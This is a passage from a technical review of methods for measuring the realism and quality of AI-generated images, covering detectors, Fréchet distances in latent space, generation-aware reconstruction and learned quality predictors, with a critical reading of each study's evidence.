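Gushchin and colleagues conclude that preference is not a direct proxy for detection difficulty. Of the seven open generators in this part, the least preferred, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo, was also the easiest to detect. But the most preferred, HiDream, was fairly easy to detect, and the hardest to detect, Kandinsky 5, ranked only fourth for preference. The preference models also rank some generators differently. Janus-Pro-7B, for example, ranks 9th of 35 with one model and 28th with another.

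Xiao also worked on PROBE, a method for training detectors introduced in *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses AIGI-Quality-Paradox only as one of seven test sets and doesn't repeat the comparison of quality scores. On this collection, PROBE raised the balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 detector from 64.8% to 87.7%, and that of a detector built on DINOv2 from 87.9% to 92.9%. With PROBE, the DINOv2 detector reached only 66.8% on images from Flux, compared with at least 97.5% on each of the other five generators.

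PROBE works by making small changes to the generator's weights so that its images fool the detector, then training the detector on those images. With p as the detector's estimated probability that an image is generated, the changes minimise

−log(1 − p) + λ · (change in the image's appearance)

The second term, weighted by λ, compares a fixed image network's activations for the new image and for the one the unmodified generator would have made, which keeps the two images similar. Quality visibly declined without this term, and the generator still produced images that exposed the detector's weaknesses when it was included. Nobody asked people to rate these images, but the method relies on changing an image's detectability much more than its appearance.

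Cao and colleagues also ran a test that seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and with Realistic Vision, a version fine-tuned to produce more photographic images, using identical prompts, starting noise and settings. Most detectors did much worse on the Realistic Vision images. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that better visual quality alone can defeat a detector, but fine-tuning changes more than visual quality. Several of the detectors were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is nearly identical to version 1.5, so they may have failed because the Realistic Vision images were less like their training images.

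Video detectors also seem to respond more to familiarity than to quality. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found that detectors do well when a generated video resembles their training data and badly when it doesn't. For detectors trained on videos from high-quality generators, videos often became easier to detect as some measures of quality improved.

Some results support the common-sense view that generated images which fool people also fool classifiers. *MiraGe* (2025) reports that its detector's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.5% across three generators as their images matched the prompts better. But that is only three data points, and an image can match its prompt without looking real. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) introduced Chameleon, a collection of generated images chosen because they fool people, and almost all of the nine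 detectors it tested also labelled them as real. Simple probes on newer encoders have since done well on Chameleon, though, so an image that fools people does not always fool a classifier.

*Human vs. AI* (2024) compared people and a detector more directly by giving 200 participants and the detector the same pictures, a mix of photographs and images made by SDXL and Fooocus from short or long prompts. The detector was nearly perfect on images at their original size, including ones that looked like photographs to people. It did worse than the average participant on the images in the study because the researchers had shrunk some of them, though shrinking a picture usually has little effect on how realistic it looks.

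The participants found images made from long, detailed prompts significantly easier to detect. The researchers suspect that a complex prompt forces the generator further from its training data and causes more visible errors. Xiao and colleagues found that images from short prompts were easier for detectors. The studies used different generators and detectors, so the contrast is weak evidence, but we would expect it if people look for mistakes in the scene and detectors respond to colour and texture.

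Comparing people's answers with a probe's scores image by image would be a better test. People's answers seem consistent enough for this to be worthwhile, since Pavão found that some portraits fooled participants more reliably than others. Researchers could compute the Spearman correlation between the share of people who call each generated image fake and the probe's score for that image. Nobody seems to have done this for the features of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

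Features designed to measure image quality can also be used to detect generated images. *Perceptual Classifiers* (2025) trained classifiers on features from two networks that rate image quality, using GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The classifiers also did well on images from the benchmark's other generators. These results don't show that the generated images looked worse, because quality networks are sensitive to compression and GenImage's format bias may have helped the classifiers.

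### Why neither probability nor a classifier measures realism

Theis's theoretical argument explains much of this. His coin-tossing example showed that the most probable result can be implausible. A model of photographs gives the probability of an image assuming it is a photograph, but we want to know whether it is one. Models of natural images generally assign high probability to a single-coloured picture, which nobody would take for a typical photograph.

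Requiring a typical probability instead of a high one also fails. Every sequence of ten fair coin tosses has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so ten heads in a row is as typical by this measure as a mixed sequence.

A two-way classifier avoids this problem because it compares two explanations of an image. If p is the distribution of photographs and q the distribution of a generator's images, the ideal classifier scores an image x by

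log q(x) − log p(x)

up to a constant. The score is higher when the generator explains the image better than photography does. But it depends on q, so the same image gets a different score when the classifier has learned to recognise a different generator. This fits the failure of Bonechi and colleagues' linear probes on generators missing from their training data. You and colleagues' comparison of U-ViT with DiT is a purer case. Neither source consists of photographs, so p drops out of the comparison altogether, and even perfect accuracy would contain no information about realism.

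Theis's solution is to replace q with S, a weighted mixture of every distribution that a computer program can generate, in which simpler programs get more weight. The score U(x) = log S(x) − log P(x), where P is the distribution of realistic images, is high when some other explanation fits the image better. Theis calls it a universal critic because it doesn't depend on a particular generator. If a generator Q takes c bits to describe, and KL is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, here also in bits), then the average score per image over B images from Q is at least

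KL − c / B

Suppose KL is 50 bits and c is 10,000. For a single image the bound is −9,950 bits, so it guarantees nothing. For 1,000 images it is 50 − 10 = 40 bits per image, and the critic will clearly detect the generator. A single blank image, however, is enough for the critic to detect the generator because it is so easy to describe.

In practice, S needs a rough substitute. Theis cites Serrà and colleagues, who compared an image's probability under a generative model with the size of its losslessly compressed file. The comparison almost eliminated a fault in which models gave higher probability to images from unrelated datasets than to images like their training data.

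The number of examples they have seen also helps explain why people and classifiers disagree. Theis describes a human judge as an observer with limited memory who has seen a few images from the source, whereas a divergence corresponds to an observer who has seen infinitely many. The classifiers trained by You and colleagues learned from 100,000 images per source, while the students had only a few reference images, so unsurprisingly only the classifiers could separate U-ViT from DiT.

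Memory alone doesn't explain the EDM2 result, because the classifiers had so many more examples that they should have beaten people there as well. One possible reason they didn't is that the students already knew what dogs and rooms look like and could notice a malformed one, while the networks, trained from scratch on the output of two similar generators, had to learn to spot such errors. The students were also asked to choose the better image, which draws on that knowledge.

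The universal critic would not be a good model of human judgment either. Theis acknowledges that it would detect flaws that people miss, so a good score is sufficient but not necessary for high perceptual quality. Given enough examples, it would flag photographs that had only passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Theis suggests using fewer alternatives in the mixture to reflect the limits of human observers, but doesn't say which to keep. For a trained classifier, the practical equivalent is to learn from people's judgments of images instead of labels of each image's source.

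## Comparing whole sets of images in latent space

FID compares sets of finished images. In a latent diffusion model, researchers can make the same comparison on the latents, before the decoder turns them into pixels. Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* to explain why the autoencoders that copy photographs most faithfully often lead to worse generated images. Their latents are the autoencoder's compressed arrays, not the denoiser activations that Bonechi and colleagues used.

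### The two kinds of latent a decoder receives

A decoder learns only from latents that the encoder made from photographs, but in use it receives latents that the generator made from noise. This wouldn't matter with a perfect generator, because the two kinds of latents would have the same distribution. Real generators only approximate that distribution.

Fang and colleagues measure the gap with a latent Fréchet distance, which uses the FID formula but computes the means and covariances from latents instead of Inception features. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a 256 × 256 image into a latent of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers.

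The generators in this test belong to iMF, a family of ImageNet models that produce a latent in a single step. The distance between encoded and generated latents was 103.64 for the smallest model (89 million parameters), 91.55 for the largest (610 million), and in between for a medium-sized one. The FIDs followed the same order, at 16.41, 11.92 and 9.41 from smallest model to largest. These are FIDs without guidance, a technique that makes images follow their class label more closely. With guidance, the FIDs were 3.47, 2.40 and 1.80, again in the same order.

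Three models are very weak evidence for a general link. Two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. The models also share a design, an autoencoder and a training set, and larger models in such a family tend to do better on most measures, so almost any measure that improves with size would have ranked them as FID did. Fang and colleagues left out a fourth model from the family, with 409 million parameters, though they used it in later experiments. Its FID without guidance was 9.26, slightly better than the largest model's, so the two rankings would still agree only if it also had the smallest latent distance.

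The size of the latent distance is also hard to interpret. It fell by 12% from the smallest model to the largest, while FID fell by 43%. Measuring the distance between two separate sets of photographs would help interpret a value like 91.55, because it would show how much of that value comes from estimating 4,096 means and a huge covariance matrix from a limited sample.

### The difference grows inside the decoder

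Fang and colleagues recorded the decoder's activations at its first layer, its bottleneck and its first up-sampling block to find where the two kinds of latent become distinguishable. At each point they used linear discriminant analysis to find the one direction that best separates the two kinds, and measured the AUROC along it. The AUROC rose with depth and reached 0.999 at the first up-sampling block, where the two kinds hardly overlap. They call this increase the decoder amplification effect.

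The name could mislead, because a decoder can't add information about where a latent came from. Its activations are a fixed function of the latent, so any classifier on the activations is also a classifier on the latents. The decoder only makes the difference easier for a linear method to detect. The 0.999 may also be somewhat too high, because the paper doesn't describe a held-out set. Even after pooling, each image has thousands of activations, and with that many, a fitted direction can separate two groups that don't really differ if it is scored on the images it was fitted to.

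In *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) decoded generated latents, encoded the resulting images again, and found that the latents changed as little as those of photographs do. Generated latents are therefore ones the encoder could have produced. A small classifier still easily separated them from the latents of photographs, so the two must be distributed differently within the same region of latent space.

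Both studies used other generators, but their results make it more likely that Stable Diffusion 1.5's features separated generated objects from photographs partly because the denoiser's latents differ statistically from latents encoded from photographs. As with You and colleagues' classifiers, a near-perfect AUROC here does not measure realism.

### Generation-aware reconstruction

Comparing the two kinds of latent gives only the end points. To see what happens between them, Fang and colleagues introduce generation-aware reconstruction (GAR), which takes a photograph part of the way towards being a generated image:

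1. Encode a photograph into its latent z.
2. Add noise: z_noisy = a·z + b·ε, where ε is random noise. The noise level is η = b / (a + b), so 0 means no noise and 1 means pure noise.
3. Let the generator denoise the result, starting from that noise level.
4. Decode the new latent into an image.
5. Repeat for a large set of photographs and compute the FID between the photographs and the outputs.

They call the result GAR-FID. At η = 0 the generator does nothing, and the score is the ordinary reconstruction FID, which measures how well the autoencoder copies photographs. At η = 1 none of the photograph remains, so the procedure is ordinary generation. As η increases from 0 to 1, the latents move steadily from the encoder's distribution towards the generator's. Ameen and Islam's detector also rebuilt images at several noise levels, but it compared each copy with its original, whereas GAR-FID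 compares whole sets of images.

Fang and colleagues tested how well GAR-FID predicts the FID of fully generated images. They used two sizes of the diffusion transformer SiT, with a separate model trained on each autoencoder's latents (13 autoencoders for the smaller size and 14 for the larger). The table gives the Spearman correlation for the larger SiT without guidance. It also gives the computing time, measured for one autoencoder, as a share of the time a full FID takes.

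| Noise level | Correlation with generation FID | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain reconstruction) | −0.34 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 82% |
| 1.0 (full generation) | 1.00 | 100% |

The correlation of 0.99 at noise level 0.8 stayed the same whichever autoencoder the researchers left out, and it ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across both model sizes, with and without guidance. But much of this correlation follows from how GAR-FID is defined. At noise level 1, GAR-FID is the same as the generation FID except that it uses a different set of reference photographs, so the correlation there is guaranteed to be near 1. At 0.8, the generator still carries out most of the generation process, and the measurement takes 82% as long as the full one. Halfway along, where the time saved would be worthwhile, the correlation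 is only 0.66. Fang and colleagues describe GAR-FID as a diagnostic, not a replacement for measuring generated images.

The correlation at the top of the table is more surprising. At −0.34 among 14 autoencoders, it is too weak to distinguish from zero, so it doesn't establish that better copying makes generation worse, only that copying quality is a poor guide to generation quality. For example, the autoencoder of FLUX.1 copies photographs almost perfectly, with a reconstruction FID of 0.16, but the larger SiT trained on its latents had a generation FID of 34.06. An autoencoder called DM-VAE copies less accurately, with a reconstruction FID of 0.72, but the generation FID was 4.65.

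### Why good copying can go with bad generation

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) propose a reason in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*. An autoencoder that has to copy images exactly benefits from placing different images far apart in latent space, because the decoder is then less likely to confuse them. But a diffusion model seems to make new images partly by blending its training examples, and a blend of two widely separated latents can fall in a region that the decoder hasn't learned to turn into a sensible image.

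They test this without a generator. For each image, they find a similar latent in the training set and decode the midpoint between the two latents. They then compute the FID between the decoded images and the originals. This interpolated FID had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the generation FID of the larger SiT without guidance. Fang and colleagues reran the test and got 0.88.

This metric is a more useful forecast than GAR-FID at 0.8 because it's available before anyone has trained a generator. But it can't distinguish between generators that use the same autoencoder, so a small and a large SiT get the same value. When Fang and colleagues pooled both sizes, its correlation fell to 0.77, while that of GAR-FID at 0.8 stayed at 0.99.

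### A bound on FID

Fang and colleagues also prove an inequality that connects the latent distance to FID:

√(generation FID) ≤ √(reconstruction FID) + L_ψ · L_D · √(latent Fréchet distance)

L_D is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs, and L_ψ is the Inception network's Lipschitz constant. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which the square root of a Fréchet distance obeys. The distance from photographs to generated images is therefore at most the distance from photographs to their autoencoder copies plus the distance from those copies to the generated images. The same decoder produces the copies and the generated images, so the distance between them is at most the distance between their latents multiplied by L_D and L_ψ.

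The proof assumes that both sets of latents follow Gaussian distributions. If they don't, the latent Fréchet distance, like FID, can miss differences beyond the means and covariances, and the inequality can fail.

Even where the bound holds, it shows how a mismatch between latents could harm images but is too loose to show how much it does. For the smallest iMF model, which has a reconstruction FID of 0.73, the inequality is true only if the product of the two constants is at least 0.31. If the product were 10, which is not large for deep networks, the bound would allow an FID above 10,000. Even if it were 0.31, the bound would allow the largest model an FID of up to 14.9, when its actual FID is 9.41. As Fang and colleagues point out, a smaller latent distance lowers the upper limit on FID but doesn't guarantee a lower FID.

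### Retraining the decoder

Changing only the decoder is a better test of whether the mismatch matters. Fang and colleagues froze the encoder and generator and trained the decoder on GAR latents with noise levels between 0.25 and 0.45. At these levels the outputs still resemble the original photographs, so the photographs can serve as training targets. FID without guidance fell from 16.41 to 12.41 for the smallest model and from 9.41 to 7.61 for the largest.

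Some of this gain comes from more training. Retraining the smallest model's decoder on ordinary photograph latents lowered FID to 15.27, while training it at a fixed noise level of 0.5 lowered FID to 11.58. Most of the improvement therefore depends on training with latents closer to the ones the generator makes. However, the retrained decoder reproduces photographs slightly less well, with reconstruction FID rising from 0.73 to 0.85. *AudioGAR* (2026) applies the method to sound and also finds that encoded and generated latents are distinguishable.

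In *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a team that shares some members with the first, trained decoders on fully generated latents instead. These latents have no original photographs, so the decoder learns to reduce the Fréchet distance between its outputs and a set of photographs. FID improved for all 11 generators, but it was one of the training targets. Distances based on other encoders are better evidence, and those results were mixed. For one generator, VAR-d24, the distance fell by 20% with DINOv2 features and by 25% with CLIP features, but rose by 18% with ConvNeXt features.

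Training directly on a Fréchet distance can lower that distance without making the images better, which Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD*. They learned a single noise pattern to add to every image from a finished generator, with the sole aim of lowering FID. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56, although the pattern was plainly visible and the pictures looked worse. In another experiment, they trained a generator on Inception features for 25,000 further steps, during which the Inception-based distance improved by 29.4% while the CLIP-based one worsened by 8.5%.

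### Which differences make up the distance

A single number also conceals what kind of difference produced it. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, published in October, split the distance into parts that belong to different directions in feature space. They treat the two sets as Gaussian distributions and use the cheapest way of moving one onto the other, which sends each point x to a point T(x). The share of a direction w is the average squared movement along it:

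FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

These shares add up to the ordinary Fréchet distance over any complete set of perpendicular directions. Suppose there are only two features. Photographs average 0 on both, generated images average 3 on the first and 1 on the second, and the two sets have the same spread. The distance is 3² + 1² = 10, and the first feature accounts for 90% of it.

Lee and Kim applied this to images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the captions of COCO photographs. The FID was 14.6. Inception has 2,048 features, but one direction accounted for 24.0% of the FID, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%.

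To interpret that direction, they wrote descriptions of 24 pairs of opposites, such as a single clean subject against a cluttered scene. For each pair, they used CLIP to select the COCO photographs that best matched each end, and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. The main direction mostly matched "composition simplicity", and the best combination of concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the main direction. Stable Diffusion's images tend to show one subject in a simple setting, even though their captions came from busier photographs. The label is approximate, since the concept's own direction accounts for only 10.9% of FID.

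The finding explains why Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID against COCO gets worse as denoising steps increase from 15 to 50, even though its scores on ImageReward, a preference model, improve. About two thirds of the increase in FID lies along the main direction, because the extra steps make the pictures even simpler and so less like COCO's.

The outcome can reverse with other reference photographs. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, computed FID over the same range of steps against six collections. As the steps increased, FID worsened against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet but improved against two collections of faces. The direction depended largely on how tightly a collection's images cluster in feature space, and replacing Inception with DINOv2 didn't remove the effect.

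Composition could also have helped Bonechi and colleagues' probes. Lee and Kim repeated their analysis with DINOv2 features and again found a main direction related to composition, though the match was looser (0.41). Along this direction, the average generated image lay 2.2 standard deviations from the average photograph. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their averages would classify about 86% of images correctly. DINOv2's features differ from Stable Diffusion's, and object outlines would remove some of the effect, but a probe could still classify many images correctly from composition alone.

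The same decomposition would work on the latent Fréchet distance, which also needs only means and covariances. It could show whether the gap between 103.64 and 91.55 comes from texture, colour or scene layout. Lee and Kim applied the decomposition to images, videos and protein structures, but not to autoencoder latents.

### Why a set-level distance can't rate one image

Suppose someone tries to compute a Fréchet distance between a single image and a set of photographs. One image has no spread, so its covariance is zero and the formula shrinks to

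‖μ − x‖² + Tr(Σ)

where x is the image's feature vector, or its latent, and μ and Σ describe the photographs. The second term is the same for every image. The score therefore depends only on how far the image is from the average photograph, and the best possible image is one that matches the average exactly. In latent space that would decode to something like a blur. An unusual but genuine photograph would get a worse score than a bland generated picture.

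The experiments with GAR also found a difference between models that appeared in sets of images but not in single images. Fang and colleagues compared each photograph with its own rebuilt copy, using LPIPS and two pixel-based measures of similarity. At every noise level, the smallest and largest iMF models scored almost the same on these measures, but the largest had a much better FID, which was computed over thousands of images.

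## Scoring one finished image

A Fréchet distance scores a whole set of images, but a person choosing between four generated pictures needs a score for each one. Some researchers estimate how many of a model's training images resemble a picture, which requires no human ratings. Others train a network on pictures that people have rated.

### Counting similar training images

Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, reason that a model makes better images in regions where it had many training examples. They collect the latents z_1 to z_N of a large sample of training images and give a new latent z_g the score

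D(z_g) = (1/N) · Σ exp(−‖z_g − z_i‖² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the N training latents. They call this the latent density score. Each training latent adds a number between 0 and 1 to the sum. With σ = 20, the paper's setting, a latent at distance 20 adds 0.61, one at distance 40 adds 0.14 and one at distance 60 adds 0.01. With a much larger σ, the score would simply rank images by their distance from the average latent, as a single-image Fréchet distance does.

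For each generator, Xu and colleagues scored 20,000 random latents against 60,000 training images. They tested VAEs of digits, clothing and faces, and StyleGAN2 GANs of faces, cats and dogs. They also tested latent diffusion models of faces, bedrooms and churches, as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The highest-scoring images look clean, while the lowest-scoring ones are often blurred or distorted. But these examples come from the top and bottom of a ranking of thousands, so they provide little evidence about the images in between.

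The numerical evidence is indirect. The researchers ranked 2,000 generated images by density and applied other automatic measures to the top of the ranking. Precision, the share of generated images that lie near real ones in a classifier's feature space, was highest for small groups from the top. The realism score, which measures how near one image lies to real ones in such a space, averaged 1.065 for the top 200 and 1.053 for the top 1,000. Like density, these measures tend to be higher for images close to typical photographs, so their agreement with density doesn't show that density tracks realism as people see it.

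The paper reports a study in which 12 people chose the more realistic of two sets of nine images, and 11 picked the set with the higher density. That is unlikely to be luck, but the study covers only 18 images, and the paper gives no correlation with human ratings.

For diffusion models, Xu and colleagues describe computing the score before denoising, and they note that the high- and low-scoring Stable Diffusion images differ only in their initial noise. The score therefore seems to be a forecast, like the scores that other methods predict before an image is finished. Scoring before generation saves time, because generating one image took 29 seconds on their hardware and computing a score took 0.4 milliseconds. To rate a finished image, a researcher would have to encode it and score the resulting latent, which the paper doesn't test for images from diffusion models.

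The score still has practical uses. When Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise new kinds of object from a single generated example, choosing examples with high density improved accuracy by 3.28% over random ones. Typical examples may be better for training a classifier whether or not they look more real. In another test, they turned a generated face to the side by moving its latent, and the score fell as the face became distorted. The method also works on 3D shapes such as chairs and aeroplanes, for which there may be no good general-purpose encoder.

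### Unusual images that look real

A realistic picture of something rare can get a low score because it lies in a sparse region. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving rare animal species and uncommon medical conditions as examples. It also appears in their own results on microscope images of breast tissue, where the lowest-scoring pictures were mostly blank but looked no worse than the others.

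Their main remedy is a smaller σ, so that only close neighbours count. Suppose an ordinary portrait has 1,000 training latents at distance 20, and a portrait of a person with a rare skin condition has 10 at distance 5, with all the others too far away to matter. With σ = 20, the sums are about 607 and 10, so the ordinary portrait scores about 60 times higher even though the unusual one is closer to real examples. With σ = 5, the sums are about 0.3 and 6, so the unusual portrait scores higher.

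This works only if the unusual image has close neighbours. A convincing picture of something absent from the training images would score low at any σ. Xu and colleagues found that a smaller σ selects more varied images, but this doesn't show that rare and common images are now scored fairly. They also suggest combining density with a separate measure of diversity, which would help in choosing a varied set but not in rating one picture.

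Theis argued on theoretical grounds that probability in general is a poor measure of realism. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested a related idea on 25 image and video generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. Fukiage added noise to each image many times and averaged the model's prediction error, a common stand-in for how improbable the image is under the model. On CSIQ, a set of photographs damaged in controlled ways, this error did not track people's quality ratings across types of damage. Deleting an object's shadow could lower the error even though it made the scene less natural.

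The results were much better when Fukiage compared two versions of the same picture. In one experiment the second version had the eyes and mouth upside down, and in another it had the wrong shadows, reflections or light direction. People rated each image for naturalness on a five-point scale. The increase in a model's error from the original to the altered version correlated with the drop in people's ratings, with Pearson correlations of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes.

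Diffusion models therefore contain information about what looks natural to people. Subtracting one error from the other removes the effect of the picture's subject and amount of detail, which otherwise dominates the errors. A newly generated picture has no natural version to subtract, so this method can't score it.

### Learning from rated photographs

Predicting people's ratings avoids the problem of density, but requires rated images. Researchers ask many people to score each image and average the scores into a mean opinion score. They then train a network to predict that average from the image alone.

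*DP-IQA* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. Resize the photograph to 512 × 512 and encode it into a latent.
2. Run the denoiser once at step 1, where there is almost no noise.
3. Record the output of all four stages of the up-sampling half.
4. Enlarge the four outputs to 64 × 64, join them, and reduce them to 8 channels with a small convolutional network.
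5. Feed the result to a three-layer network that outputs a single score.

Fu and colleagues also give the denoiser text. For every photograph, it receives the same 1,925 descriptions, which combine 11 kinds of scene, 35 kinds of distortion and 5 levels of quality, such as "a photo of an animal with realistic blur distortion, which is of bad quality". The autoencoder discards some of the fine detail that people notice, so a separate small network passes details from the pixels directly to the denoiser. Without this network, the Spearman correlation with human scores fell from 0.893 to 0.875 on one dataset and from 0.942 to 0.932 on another.

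The table compares DP-IQA's Spearman correlation on four collections of ordinary photographs with that of the best competing method in the paper. For each collection, Fu and colleagues trained on 80% of the photographs and tested on the rest.

| Dataset | Photographs | DP-IQA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIVE | 1,162 | 0.893 | 0.877 |
| KonIQ-10k | 10,073 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| SPAQ | 11,125 | 0.923 | 0.930 |
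| FLIVE | 39,810 | 0.579 | 0.582 |

DP-IQA's predictions closely match people's ratings on three of the datasets, but it clearly outperforms other methods only on the smallest. When Fu and colleagues trained it on KonIQ-10k and tested it on CLIVE, the correlation was 0.833, lower than the 0.853 of Q-Align, which is built on a large vision-language model.

The best version of DP-IQA adjusts all 1.19 billion of the model's parameters. With the denoiser frozen and only the new layers from steps 4 and 5 trained, the correlation was 0.849 on CLIVE and 0.908 on KonIQ-10k. With the full model trained from random weights, it was 0.569 and 0.784. So most of the benefit comes from Stable Diffusion's original training, and further adjustment adds a few points.

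Fu and colleagues also compared frozen networks by training only a linear model on each. On KonIQ-10k, Stable Diffusion scored 0.908, ResNet-50 0.821, CLIP 0.800 and DINOv2 0.665. The Stable Diffusion figures may not come from a linear model on frozen features, because on both datasets they are identical to the paper's figures for a version of DP-IQA that uses only the last up-sampling stage.

*GenzIQA* (De, Mitra and Soundararajan, 2024) uses the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which compute how strongly each position in the image relates to each word of the prompt. It starts from the prompts "Good Photo" and "Bad Photo", then adjusts the prompts and part of the attention layers until the strength of these relations predicts human scores. On KonIQ-10k, the correlation with human scores was 0.184 without any adjustment and 0.750 after training on CLIVE.

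Both methods work best with little noise. GenzIQA's results were fairly steady up to step 300 and much worse beyond step 400. Running more denoising steps before extracting the attention maps also lowered the correlation on KonIQ-10k, from 0.747 after one step to 0.562 after five. An earlier paper, *Diffusion Model Based Visual Compensation Guidance and Visual Difference Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), trains its own diffusion model to repair a damaged photograph and uses the difference between the damaged and repaired versions as a clue to quality. Fu and colleagues object that the repaired images often differ too much from the originals, which adds distortions that nobody has rated.

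### A sharp picture of a six-fingered hand

DP-IQA was trained on photographs with faults such as blur, noise, compression and bad exposure. Cameras don't add a sixth finger to a hand or fuse a chair to the wall behind it, so none of the training ratings penalise such errors. DP-IQA might well give a high score to a sharp, well-lit image of a six-fingered hand. Fu and colleagues did not test it on generated images.

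People who rate generated images also consider more than technical quality. *DREAM* (2025), a benchmark for the realism of deepfakes, lists photorealism, local defects, attractiveness and the match between image and prompt among the things raters may judge. Several research groups have collected such ratings. The descriptions in the table come from *Bridging Adversarial and Collaborative Learning for AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

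| Dataset | Images | Generators | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIQA-1K | 1,080 | 2 | Overall quality |
| AGIQA-3K | 2,982 | 6 | Quality, match to prompt |
| AIGCIQA2023 | 2,400 | 6 | Quality, authenticity, match to prompt |
| AGIQA-20K | 20,000 | 15 | Overall quality |
| EvalMi-50K | 50,400 | 24 | Quality, match to prompt |

Experiments on AGIQA-3K confirm that findings from photographs don't always apply to generated images. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) describes a correction that brings the quality scores of vision-language models closer to human ratings. Fitting the correction to photographs from KonIQ-10k improved results on generated images by at most 0.005, which was not statistically significant. Fitting it to 1,988 generated images instead improved all 20 versions on held-out images from prompts not used in fitting.

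Some networks transfer better than others. In *Learning Where to Look and How to Judge* (2026), ReLIQS, which is built on an old version of CLIP, learned from KonIQ-10k and did worse on AGIQA-3K than Q-Align, which is built on a newer vision-language model. The researchers suspect that the newer model had already seen generated images in its original training. Zhou and colleagues gave the same explanation for the success of newer encoders as detectors. After training on AGIQA-3K, ReLIQS slightly outperformed a variant of Q-Align also tuned on that dataset.

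### Diffusion features on rated generated images

De and colleagues trained and tested GenzIQA on three of these datasets separately. Its Spearman correlations were 0.840 on AGIQA-1K, 0.832 on AGIQA-3K and 0.835 on AIGCIQA2023. The best of three older methods scored 0.670, 0.808 and 0.809. So a diffusion model can learn to predict ratings of generated images quite well, though GenzIQA has a big lead only on the smallest dataset.

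Yadav, Ta and Liu (2025) make a fairer comparison with other encoders in *Revisiting Vision-Language Foundations for No-Reference Image Quality Assessment*. They added the same small prediction network to seven image networks and lightly fine-tuned each one with the same procedure. The diffusion model was CleanDIFT, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 adapted to produce features from images without added noise. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over three runs.

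| Network | CLIVE (photographs) | KonIQ-10k (photographs) | AGIQA-1K (generated) | AGIQA-3K (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.887 | 0.953 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.826 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.861 |
| CLIP | 0.850 | 0.914 | 0.839 | 0.846 |
| DINOv3 | 0.764 | 0.910 | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| DINOv2 | 0.753 | 0.923 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.841 | 0.831 |
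| ResNet-152 | 0.624 | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.668 |

SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with captions, ranks first on all four datasets. Stable Diffusion ranks third on two and fifth on the other two. These results contradict those of Fu and colleagues, who reported that diffusion features did much better than CLIP and DINOv2. The fine-tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since it can bring out information that a linear model on frozen features would miss.

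*LGDM* (Saini, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion features in a more elaborate way and does better. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged, collects activations from several layers and denoising steps, and steers the latent during denoising with features from a separate network for judging quality. In the comparison by Yadav and colleagues, LGDM scored 0.891 on AGIQA-1K, above SigLIP 2, and 0.863 on AGIQA-3K, slightly below it. Some of this performance comes from the separate quality network, so the scores don't cleanly measure what the diffusion features contain.

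Differences this small may not mean much. *Patch Knowledge Transfer for Efficient AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports two runs of the same baseline with different random seeds, which gave correlations of 0.866 and 0.888 on AGIQA-1K. The gaps between most of the good methods in the table above are about this size or smaller. On AGIQA-3K the two runs gave 0.892 and 0.904, somewhat higher than the diffusion-based methods, though the experiments used different splits of the data.

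Methods that use no human ratings have improved too. Without ratings, *ELIQ* (2026) reached 0.801 on AGIQA-3K, 0.767 on AIGCIQA2023 and 0.786 on AGIQA-20K. With a limited number of ratings, it reached 0.876, 0.837 and 0.856. The latent density score needs no ratings either, but nobody seems to have computed it for these images and compared it with the human ratings. The test would be easy because the images and ratings are public and the autoencoder can turn any finished image into a latent.

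Predictors may also achieve high correlations on these datasets partly by recognising which generator made each image. According to *APEX* (2026), AGIQA-3K's images come from ten generator settings, ranging from AttnGAN, an early text-to-image GAN, to Midjourney and SDXL. If people rated AttnGAN's images about 1 out of 5 and Midjourney's about 4, a model that identified the generator and always predicted its average rating would rank most pairs of images correctly, but it could not choose the better of two Midjourney images. Bonechi and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion's features can identify some generators, so any predictor that uses these features could do the same. Computing correlations separately within each generator would show how much of the agreement with human ratings comes from this shortcut.

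## Predicting quality scores from a half-finished image

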